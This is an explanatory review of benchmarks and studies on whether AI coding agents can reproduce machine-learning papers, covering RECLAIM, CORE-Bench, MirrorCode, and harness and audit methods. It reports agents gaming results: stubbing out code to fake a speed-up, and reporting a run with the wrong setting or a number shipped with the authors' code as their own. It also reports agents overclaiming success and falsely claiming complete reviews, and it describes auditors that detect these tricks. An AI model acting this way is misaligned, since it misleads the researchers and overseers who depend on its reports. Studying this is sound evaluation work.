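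PaperBench's clean rerun would not necessarily expose such a trick, because the formula would produce the same numbers again. The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades result items, though it might notice the trick in the code when it grades the other items.

The 34% figure is from early 2026, and GPT-5.3-Codex is no longer a leading model, so current agents may do better. Many of these failures happened because the agents rarely checked their own work. They seldom tested a routine on a case with a known answer or traced a strange output to its cause. In one electrodynamics task, Codex's scripts finished without an error message but produced no output.

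## How often do agents recover the number a paper reports?

PaperBench gives an agent credit for each part of a method it builds correctly, even if the final result is wrong. Anyone who wants to use the method also needs to know whether it performs as the paper says. In September 2026, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues released *RECLAIM*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover one chosen result per paper. The best agents recovered that result for 15% to 41% of papers, depending on what the authors had released. The agents ran on relatively cheap models, so these figures don't show what the strongest models can do.

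### What counts as success

Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them into three tiers:

- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and model weights, so the agent only has to run them.
- Retrain (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write the method from the paper. The data are public.

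Each paper has one target result, chosen before any agent started, from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. One paper proposes SharpZO, a gradient-free way to adapt a model that links images and text. Its target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, using a particular version of CLIP and 16 labelled examples per class. The agent has to run that experiment itself and get a result within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the reported value if the paper states none. For SharpZO, the 5% limit would accept anything from 75.4% to 83.4%.

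The test is looser for some papers. For 62 of the 100, the agent has to come close to a reported number, as with SharpZO. For another 21, the method only has to beat a baseline by any margin in the agent's measurements, and for 14 the measurements have to clear a threshold.

The agent receives the paper's source text, links to the released materials and the target, but it has to work out the experiment's settings and install the software itself. It can take up to 300 steps in a simple harness. It gets 8, 32 or 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, depending on how much computation the experiment needs.

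### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

An agent can report 79.42% without having run anything, so an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, audits every attempt and treats the agent's report as unverified. The judge first finds the target number in the paper and checks which dataset, model and settings produced it. It then opens the files the agent cites and looks for the command that computed the agent's number and for evidence that the command ran, such as training logs and output files of a plausible size.

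The auditor also looks for tricks by searching the agent's code for the reported value, in case someone typed it in, and checking whether a results file is older than the run. If the agent saved its model's predictions, the auditor can write a short script to recompute the metric from them, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. Any serious breach sets the score to zero, as happened in 55 attempts. In one of them, MiniMax-M2.7 had to reproduce a speed-up from replacing parts of a language model with a faster approximation. When the real method missed the target, the agent made those parts return zeros, which is even faster but doesn't implement the method.

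### Results by tier

Four models each attempted every paper once: Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and three Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

| Tier | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run (34 papers) | 14 (41%) | 9 (26%) | 5 (15%) | 3 (9%) |
| Retrain (33) | 9 (27%) | 9 (27%) | 6 (18%) | 5 (15%) |
| Reimplement (33) | 4 (12%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 2 (6%) |
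| All (100) | 27 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

That makes 73 successes in 400 attempts, or 18%. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for GPU time, which works out to $66 per success. These figures exclude the cost of the audit.

Missing code lowered the agents' success rate more than missing weights did. Across the four agents, the success rate was 23% for Run papers, 22% for Retrain papers and 10% for Reimplement papers. Gundersen and colleagues found a similar drop among human researchers when papers came with data but no code, although they used older papers and a looser definition of success.

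On Retrain papers, Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial result in 23 of 33 attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 22, but each fully succeeded in only nine. A partial result usually means that the agent ran the right experiment but its number missed the target.

Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, but the budgets were generous, so this figure is a poor measure of how much work the agents left undone. SharpZO's experiment, for example, should take about four minutes on an H100, and the agent had eight hours. The benchmark's estimates of the GPU time the experiments need are a fairer comparison. They add up to about 4,600 GPU-hours for all 400 attempts, and the agents used 1,888, or about 41%.

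The shortfall was largest for the experiments that needed the most GPU time. The twelve papers with a 96-hour budget need about 54 hours each by the same estimates, but the agents spent about six hours per attempt, and only one of the 48 attempts succeeded. More GPU time alone would therefore not have helped much. Some agents got stuck before the main run, and others stopped when they could have continued. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, measured 39% on a set of arithmetic word problems where the paper reports about 46%. It considered another run of about two hours but stopped with 31 hours left, and honestly reported that its result was below the paper's.

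### Where the attempts went wrong

A language model read the record of each attempt and assigned the attempt one main outcome. The table compares the two strongest agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, with the two weakest. The total of 72 successes is one fewer than the auditor's 73 because the model gave one successful attempt a different label.

| Main outcome | All 400 attempts | Two strongest agents | Two weakest agents |
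|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 | 49 | 23 |
| Right experiment, result outside tolerance | 76 | 53 | 23 |
| Method rebuilt but never checked | 63 | 20 | 43 |
| Wrong experiment | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| Wrong released file or data measured | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| Software would not install or build | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 | 7 | 6 |
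| Reported a number shipped with the code | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| No label | 28 | 16 | 12 |

The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper. Of the 63 cases, 38 were Reimplement papers. A paper often prints a baseline's score next to its own method's, so the agent can check its baseline before building the new part. On one classification paper, MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt the baseline and got 54.2%, where the paper reports 61.4%. That gap meant something in the data or the training was already wrong, but the agent added the new method anyway and reached 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

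In the 46 wrong-experiment cases, the agent ran something other than the target experiment. Qwen3.6-27B had to reproduce a route-planning result with an optional feature, called MVDF, turned off. It passed the setting `--MVDF False`, but the released script converted the text to a true-or-false value in a way that makes any non-empty text true:

```
bool("False")   # gives True
```

Because of a bug, the feature stayed on even when the agent set it to off. The agent noticed that it got the same 2.86% error with either setting and diagnosed the bug. One step later, it wrote that it was running with the feature off, and it reported 2.86% as a reproduction of the paper's 3.25%. The paper lists 2.86% as the result with the feature on.

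Another 38 attempts measured the wrong released model, dataset or data split. The authors were partly responsible, since the released files for seven papers state a different setting from the paper itself. In nine cases, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, then reported a passing number from the authors' files instead of its own result.

Stronger agents had far fewer installation failures and unchecked rebuilds, and they were less likely to fail before producing a number. They ran the wrong experiment somewhat less often. They were no better at avoiding the wrong file, but most of those cases came from two agents, Muse Spark 1.2 (15) and MiniMax-M2.7 (13), one from each group, so the problem may depend more on the particular model than on its strength.

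### What the successful attempts did

Agents ran the paper's own script instead of writing a replacement in 58 of the 73 successes (79%), compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Part of that difference comes from the tiers, because agents have no script to run for papers without code and also fail more often on them. The gap was smaller for small trial runs, which agents did in 45 of the successes (62%) and 148 of the failures (49%).

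Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced the reported score for TAMI, a method for predicting links in a network that changes over time, after fixing a bug in the released training script. The paper sets a parameter called gamma to 0.9. The script accepts this setting but never passes it to the part of the model that uses it, so the model trains with the default of 0.5 and shows no error. Muse Spark 1.2 found the bug by reading the code and fixed it by changing one line. Its five training runs then scored between 98.88 and 98.92, compared with the paper's 98.89.

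Successful agents also disclosed such changes and showed that they did not alter the graded calculation. When they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before using GPU time on the full experiment.

### How far to trust the rates

Three human graders, who had not seen the auditor's scores, scored the 396 attempts that started. The auditor's verdicts on success matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. If the graders found about as many successes as the auditor, which found 73, they would dispute roughly 13 of those and count a similar number of the auditor's failures as successes.

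The audit was probably too strict in the case of CQ-DINO, an object-detection paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the paper's released model and got exactly the reported score of 46.3. The auditor marked the attempt as not reproduced because the target described training the model for 24 passes over the data. But agents are instructed to evaluate a released model instead of retraining it, and the benchmark's compute estimate for this experiment is only 0.64 GPU-hours, enough for little more than an evaluation.

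The 5% tolerance can also be too generous. LayerNorm Scaling changes how a language model is built, and its target is a perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The paper reports 26.73 for the same model without the change, which is within 5% of the target, so a model that didn't use the method could pass the numerical check. In the released code, a renamed option meant that the method never switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed this, then measured 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. The attempt counted as a success, although the method's advantage was only 0.14, compared with about one point in the paper. The agent trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

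No person repeated the experiments on the same computers. When an attempt ran the right experiment but missed the paper's number, as 76 did, it is impossible to tell whether the agent made a mistake, the paper's result was unusually lucky or the hardware caused the difference. Some standard packages have no ready-made version for the cluster's processors, which caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight installation failures on Run papers. MiniMax-M2.7 also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have made it weaker.

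Each agent had only one attempt per paper, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 14 of 34 papers, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 58%. The highest success rate without code was 15%, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, a difference of one paper.

Training data may have inflated the results. All four models came out after the papers, so they may have been trained on the papers' official code, and a memorised fix would count as a success. This affects the Run and Retrain papers most, because the other papers have no official code to memorise. The results may therefore overstate how much released code helps an agent with a paper outside its training data. The unfamiliar hardware limits the effect, since a memorised setup often wouldn't run on it. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their selection process so that others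 can repeat it with each year's new papers, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

### Would the leading models do better?

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Other studies suggest that leading models would do much better at rerunning released code, but provide less evidence about rebuilding a method.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents the code for 54 social science papers and ran each agent three times. Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code, answered every question correctly for 78.0% of the papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, in Codex, did so for 35.8%. Both agents recognised all ten tasks for which the supplied code or data were insufficient. Recent models have also come close to the maximum score on CORE-Bench, another test of rerunning released code. But social science analyses usually need much less computing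 than training a neural network, so neither result can be applied directly to machine-learning papers.

The evidence on rebuilding methods comes from a task with much tighter limits. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed results figures from 100 well-known papers and asked agents to reproduce each figure by running experiments. The agents had an hour and one-seventh of an H200 GPU, so they often had to design a smaller but faithful version of the experiment. An LLM judge scored how closely the figure matched the original, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time and whether it acted honestly.

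Falck and colleagues also trained a small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5 as its coding tool. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields that it hadn't trained on. Its average score on the second set was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. The researchers report that Faraday was more likely to implement the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding outputs, and that it avoided shortcuts that made its results look better. Strong coding models can therefore still improve on the scientific side of the work. Some of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this judge rewards, although human experts also preferred its work on a sample where the judge had put it ahead.

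None of these studies gives a reproduction rate for a leading model on recent machine-learning papers. A leading model would most likely do much better than the 41% for papers with everything released. For papers without code, the evidence is too limited for a confident estimate.

### Papers with several claims

Testing agents on a single result can make a paper look easier to reproduce than it is, because most papers support their argument with several. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a project with ten required claims. The project came from a paper on SPINT, a method for decoding movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change between sessions. Four claims concern how the method works, and six concern what the experiments must show. The main claim requires the decoder to beat every baseline on all three subjects.

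The agents received the data and a brief with the research problem and the core idea, but not the paper. They had up to 72 hours and one GPU to review the literature, plan the experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. This is harder than reimplementing a published method. Jiang and colleagues ran nine systems, including leading models, twice each, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded every run.

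GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 70.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.4 and Kimi K3 with 59.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.2. Every system scored lower on running experiments than on planning them, and the average scores were 42.2 for running and 60.9 for planning.

The nine systems met few of the required claims. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 judged that together they had met 14 of their 90 claims, and none had met more than four. It counted 16 in the second run. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, counting 5 in the first run and 9 in the second, so the exact number depends heavily on the judge. On a second paper, the systems met 25 of 88.

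Repeating an experiment rarely changed the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol tried six times to improve the main decoding result and raised its score on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54, which still fell short. Adding research tools around the model didn't help either. The plain Codex harness scored 45.0 with GPT-5.5, while four systems with extra research skills or a built-in research workflow scored between 21.4 and 43.0 with the same model.

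In a separate test, three agents received the paper's claims, method and experiment plan in neutral wording before they started the experiments, and their execution scores rose by 19 to 31 points. This test is closer to implementing a published paper, and the increase suggests that some of the failures began in the agents' own plans.

The evidence covers only two papers, and both may have been in the models' training data.

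### When agents report success

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported establishing eight of the ten SPINT claims. Claude Opus 5 judged that they had established three and four, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol met its third claim about 16 minutes into the experiments and never met a fourth, but the number it reported as successful later rose from three to eight.

In *RECLAIM*, agents claimed success in 128 attempts, while the auditor confirmed 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 accounts for much of the excess, with 43 claims and 10 confirmed successes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer successes (19) than the auditor confirmed (27).

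The same DeepSeek model was much more likely to overstate its work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line unique to it. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. DeepSeek-V4-Flash falsely claimed a complete review in 42 of its 67 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 in 36 of 61 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 of 59.

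The instructions may explain the difference. *RECLAIM* warns agents that an adversarial auditor will trace every number, while the file-review requests were ordinary. The warning wasn't enough for MiniMax-M2.7, though.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The equivalent in a reproduction would be an agent reporting that a method works on all ten datasets after testing it on only seven.

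Judges don't always agree on what counts as a false claim. *K-Bench* (2026) had three LLM judges assess each of 1,602 agent runs on real scientific requests. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%.

Some false reports contain real measurements. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates numbers that no experiment produced from real results that the agent reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Qwen3.6-27B's 2.86% is an example of the second kind, so a search for invented data wouldn't catch it. Catching it requires comparing the run's settings with those in the paper.

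Agents are poor at making such checks from code alone. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that agents declare a software request finished once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake, and that the next request then fails about twice as often. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The auditor in *RECLAIM* did much better, probably because it had a fixed target from the paper and a record of the commands that produced each number.

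## What makes agents' reproductions more reliable?

Agents can stop too early, run the wrong experiment or report a success they didn't achieve. Researchers have tried three remedies: a better harness, a target the agent can check its work against, and a person working alongside the agent. The evidence is strongest for better harnesses, because several studies have compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. But nearly all of those comparisons either grade code without running it or start from code that the paper's authors released, so they provide little evidence on whether a better harness helps an agent reproduce a paper's reported numbers from the paper alone.

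### Planning before coding

PaperCoder, the harness that Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Paper2Code*, makes a model plan a whole program before writing any of it. A model that turns a long paper into code in one pass struggles to keep the files consistent with each other. PaperCoder splits the work into three stages:

1. Planning. The model lists what it has to build, including the training objective, the data processing and the evaluation. It then decides which files the program needs, orders them so that each comes after the files it depends on, and collects the settings in one file that a person can check and change.
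2. Analysis. The model writes a specification for each file, covering its inputs, its outputs and anything the paper requires of it.
3. Coding. The model writes the files one at a time in the planned order. For each one, it sees the paper, the plan, the specification and all the code written so far.

For speculative decoding, the plan would put the rule for keeping guesses in a file that comes before the timing script. That file's specification would give the formulas for keeping a guess and for replacing a rejected one.

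Seo and colleagues compared PaperCoder with PaperBench's own two harnesses on the benchmark's code-only variant, which awards points for code that appears correct. With o3-mini, PaperCoder scored 45.1%, and the better of the other two scored 16.4%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model on this test, the scores were 51.1% and 35.4%, so PaperCoder's lead was about half as large.

Adding all the planning steps raised an LLM judge's rating of the code from 3.28 to 3.72 out of 5, compared with giving the model only the paper. The test used a set of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). As the steps were added one by one, the rating fell to 3.13 when the model had a list of files but no order for writing them, then rose to 3.60 once it had the order.

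The choice of model made a much bigger difference. When Seo and colleagues put a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, into PaperCoder, the judge's rating was 1.78, compared with 3.66 for o3-mini.

PaperCoder's three stages don't include running the code. Seo and colleagues ran it afterwards for five papers and had to change an average of 0.81% of the lines to make it work. In a case study of five repositories, four reproduced the paper's results at least in part, and one failed because of a mistake in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Seo and colleagues also graded ten PaperBench papers on the full checklist, using a model to repair any crashes. PaperCoder scored 28.5%, and the other two harnesses scored 11.2% and 2.6%.

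The 28.5% is a reason to doubt another of their results. When an LLM judge had only the paper to compare the code with, it rated PaperCoder's code at about 4.7 out of 5 and the authors' own code at about 4.8. The papers were different, but a judge that scores the two almost equally is probably too generous. People also liked the code. First authors ranked PaperCoder's version of their own paper top in 22 of 25 comparisons, and 92% of the human judges thought it would make reproduction easier than starting from scratch. Many of the remaining errors were in data processing, which papers often describe loosely.

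### Looking for details in related work

*AutoReproduce* (2025) describes a harness that searches earlier work for details missing from the paper being reproduced. The agent reviews the literature, follows the paper's citations to related papers and their code, a step called paper lineage, and then writes its own code. If a paper doesn't give a learning rate but takes its training set-up from an earlier project, the agent may find the value in that project's code. The harness also runs quick unit tests to check that the code works. The version published in 2026 reports better results than earlier systems on PaperBench and on a purpose-built benchmark.

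Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReproAgent* that agents lose track of a paper's details over a long run and never see the details the paper omits. Their harness therefore keeps a written contract throughout the work, containing requirements for the code drawn from passages of the paper and evidence from related repositories. The agent consults the contract when it writes each file and again when it repairs the code. With both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent had the highest average score on the code-only variant among harnesses using the same model.

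Details borrowed from a related repository may be wrong, because the authors may have departed from the usual practice at exactly that point. An agent can't tell from the repository whether they did. It has to run the experiment, which the code-only variant doesn't require. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, criticizes paper-to-code generators in general for the same reason, because code that compiles is much weaker evidence than code that reproduces the paper's numbers.

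Better models have also reduced the need for elaborate planning. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on the code-only variant with the simple BasicAgent harness, while PaperCoder scored 51.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Despite the doubts about comparing such scores, a gap this large suggests that poor planning is no longer agents' main limitation.

### One model in several harnesses

Harnesses still make a large difference when agents have to run code. CORE-Bench tests agents on research projects whose code is known to work. The agent gets the code, the data and a readme file, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

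In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revisited CORE-Bench after the leading agents had come close to the maximum score. Their agents' logs revealed errors in 15 tasks of the hardest version. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as an answer already in a results file. They corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones, which left 39. The best agent still scored 100%. Several agents also scored at least 94.7% on 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, so the high scores weren't limited to the original fields.

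Rerunning working code is therefore close to solved, but only with a suitable harness:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Claude Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied slightly between rows, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in Codex and CORE-Agent and scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent. For both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one harness solved every task, so the tasks these models failed were ones they could solve.

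The logs show how the harness changed what the model did. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to rerun a classification experiment. In Codex, the program crashed because a file path was too long for one of its components. The agent found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In CORE-Agent, the same model found the data folder empty because the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

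Agents that fixed the fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that gave up on that code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. Agents may rewrite code when a task is already going badly, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, it makes sense for engineers to tell agents to try repairing released code before replacing it.

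*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research code with more and more of it removed. Agents that could debug their work did better than fixed pipelines. They also did much better with several attempts than with one, but extra attempts only help someone who can recognise the successful one.

### Turning each claim into a target

A paper's claims can serve as that check if the agent has to record evidence for each of them. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, built this requirement into a skill, a package of instructions and small programs that an existing coding agent can load. The agent first goes through the paper and lists every computational claim it has to reproduce. Each becomes a target with its own record. For speculative decoding, one such record might look like this, with an invented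 measurement:

```
claim        about 3x faster on translation
rule         measured speed-up of at least 2.7x (set before judging the result)
run          command, start and end times, log, output files
method       sampler.py, with the equation it implements
comparison   2.9x measured, about 3x reported
status       matched
```

The agent works on one target at a time. Separate programs check each target and mark it as matched only if none of its evidence is missing. They also compare the agent's output with the paper's own figures to catch direct copies. The work counts as complete only when every target is matched and appears in a final report. Records are kept in files, so the agent can resume after an interruption or after its context window fills up.

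Hans and Bilionis tried the skill on four papers, with three independent runs on each. The papers apply machine learning to physical systems, for example by training a neural network to solve an equation. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, wasn't allowed to use the authors' code. All twelve runs finished, taking between 1.2 and 13 hours each, and the agent matched all 158 targets.

Agents did much better here than in *RECLAIM*, but the conditions were easier. The four papers date from 2016 to 2023, and GPT-5.4 has probably seen other people's implementations of at least the older ones. Two of the papers had experiments small enough for a laptop, and a computing cluster was available for the others. If the agent stopped early, up to ten automatic prompts told it to continue. The study had no comparison run without the skill, so it can't show how much of the success was due to the skill.

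The total of 158 matches depends partly on how finely the agent divided the papers into targets. For one paper, the agent set 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third, mostly because in the third it gave each panel of a figure its own target.

The numbers varied too. Hans and Bilionis picked 13 numerical results, set a fixed limit on the error for each, based on the accuracy the original paper reported, and checked all three runs against it. They expressed the margin as a logarithm:

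```
headroom = log10(limit / error)

coefficient in Burgers' equation, least accurate run    log10(10% / 7.3%)   =  0.14
the same coefficient, most accurate run                 log10(10% / 0.014%) =  2.85
solution of the Schrödinger equation, third run         log10(1% / 4.8%)    = -0.68
```

A positive value means the result was within the limit, and each additional point means the error was ten times smaller. The Burgers coefficient passed in every run, but its error was about 500 times larger in one run than in another. Of the 39 results, 37 were within the limit. The Schrödinger solution was one of the two that weren't, but the agent still marked it as matched because the agent had written the rule for that target itself. The checking programs could confirm that a rule existed and that the agent had applied it, but they could not check whether the rule was strict enough.

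Hans and Bilionis estimate that another attempt to reproduce one of these numbers would fall within the limit 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the paper. This is probably a better guide to the method's reliability than the 158 matches.

The SPINT project provides stronger evidence that a clear target helps, because three agents ran their experiments much better when they had the paper's claims and plan from the start.

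### Rebuilding a program the agent can run

Agents have managed much longer projects when they could compare their work with a working original. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The programs include command-line utilities, data tools and programming-language interpreters. For each program, the agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original on any input to see its output. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden tests that make up about a third of the total.

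One of the programs was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one rare case in a command for editing dates, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

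When the full benchmark came out in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), says leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen them in training, but agents also rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation.

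All of this used a simple harness with tools for running commands, editing files and scoring the code against the visible tests. Agents could work for days without an elaborate plan, probably because they could always check what was still wrong.

Rebuilding a program from its behaviour is easier than rebuilding a method from a paper, even when the program is much larger. In MirrorCode, an agent that is unsure how gotree handles an unusual input can run the original program on that input and get an exact answer within moments. An agent that is unsure how large to make a comparison network, because a phrase like "activated parameters" is ambiguous, has only the paper's description and a few reported numbers. Testing each guess may take a full training run. The result also changes with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, so a small mismatch could be a mistake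 or chance.

Researchers can make their papers more like MirrorCode tasks by publishing more intermediate results, such as a baseline's score or the loss after the first hundred training steps. An agent could then find where its version first departs from the original.

### Working alongside a person

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on reproducing papers with and without an agent. They chose 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with one target result for each. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, attempted ten papers each. Each used Codex running GPT-5.4 on five of these, chosen at random, and could search the web but not use generative AI on the other five. Nobody worked on a paper they had helped to select, and each session could last up to three hours.

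Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the 25 with the agent did. The agent was most useful for installing software, which it helped with in every session, and for running the code.

In 19 of the 25 sessions, the agent did everything after the person started it. In the other six, the person contributed anything from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. One agent spent a long time on an approach that didn't work, then stopped to ask the person, as its instructions required. It proposed an alternative, the person agreed, and the alternative worked.

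The experiment shows that an agent saves a person time. It doesn't show that a person makes an agent more reliable, because no agents worked alone for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the results were right, because Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to check them against. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using an agent. There were only five of them, so the twofold speed-up may not hold for other people or fields.

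Asking an agent how confident it is doesn't help much in deciding which of its results to check. Nadgir and colleagues had five Codex agents rate their confidence after each CORE-Bench task. The agents' confidence averaged 32%, although they were right 93% of the time. Their ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Reproducing a conference in 19 days

The largest test of people and agents working together was the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge. Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv organised it to reproduce the main claims of every paper at the conference, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Participants chose a paper, set a coding agent to work on it and published a log of the experiments, claim by claim. An automated judge then assessed each log.

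Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, about one in nine.

One verified claim is a low bar, because the papers averaged about 16 extracted claims and three logs each. Only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. But 12% isn't a reproduction rate for agents either, because missing code or data and small-scale tests left many claims undecided. Hugging Face also offered only $20 of GPU credit per person, to the first 750 people who asked, and many papers would need far more than that.

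The challenge found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But some claims that agents had reported as false turned out to be true when people reviewed them. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and to judge results that can't be expressed as a number.

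It is unclear how closely people supervised the agents. An analysis of the challenge's records, posted on Hugging Face, mentions one participant with 267 falsified claims, or about 14 per day of the challenge, too many for anyone to check carefully.

### Deciding what counts as a match

The same analysis found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had verified for one participant and rejected for another. A single model, GLM-5.2, assessed every log, so the disagreements didn't come from using different judges. In one case, two agents tested the same corollary, a mathematical statement about a network's behaviour that depends on a value α. One tested 60 network widths at α = 2/3, the end of the range the corollary covers, and found that it failed. The other tested four smaller values of α at three widths and found that it held. Both ran real experiments, but their verdicts differed because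 they chose different cases.

Hans and Bilionis found similar disagreement between runs of the same agent. For one of the papers on neural networks for physical equations, the three runs chose the same kind of rule for only 5 of the 11 claims they shared. One run might require a number to match, while another might accept a similar pattern.

None of the three remedies settles this question. A harness can make sure the agent runs and records the experiment, but someone still has to decide which experiment would support the claim and how closely the result must match the paper's. *RECLAIM* avoids the problem by choosing one result and one tolerance per paper in advance. This is practical for a benchmark, but an engineer with a new paper has to do that work alone.

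None of them can recover unpublished information, either. One of the papers in the skill study, on a method called SINDy, includes an example of fluid flowing past a cylinder. It describes the simulation but omits the simulated data and some preprocessing details. The agent reproduced the shape of the flow's behaviour in every run, but without that data it couldn't check the equation's coefficients digit by digit.

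## Can agents rebuild a sim-to-real method in simulation?

Robot-learning papers often claim that a controller works both in a simulator and on a physical robot. Without a robot, an agent can check only the simulator result. Coding agents can now train simulated robots to follow complicated movements, and the best of these controllers keep working when a hidden test changes the physics. But in most studies, the agent starts from a task description and a ready-made simulator, not from a paper. In the project that came closest to rebuilding a published method, the method never worked.

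### How sim-to-real transfer works

Many robot-learning methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. At every step, the policy, usually a neural network, turns the latest sensor readings into an action, and a formula called the reward scores the outcome. For a walking robot, the reward might add points for moving at the requested speed and subtract them for jerky movements or a fall. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over one attempt.

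Training a robot by trial and error can take millions of attempts, which would wear out a physical one. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once and reset each one after a fall. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2022 project that trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The policies also worked on the physical robot.

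Transfer often fails because the policy learns the simulator's physics, including its errors. Real motors respond a little late, real floors are more or less slippery than simulated ones, and real sensors add noise. A policy may earn a high return with a movement that works only in the simulator.

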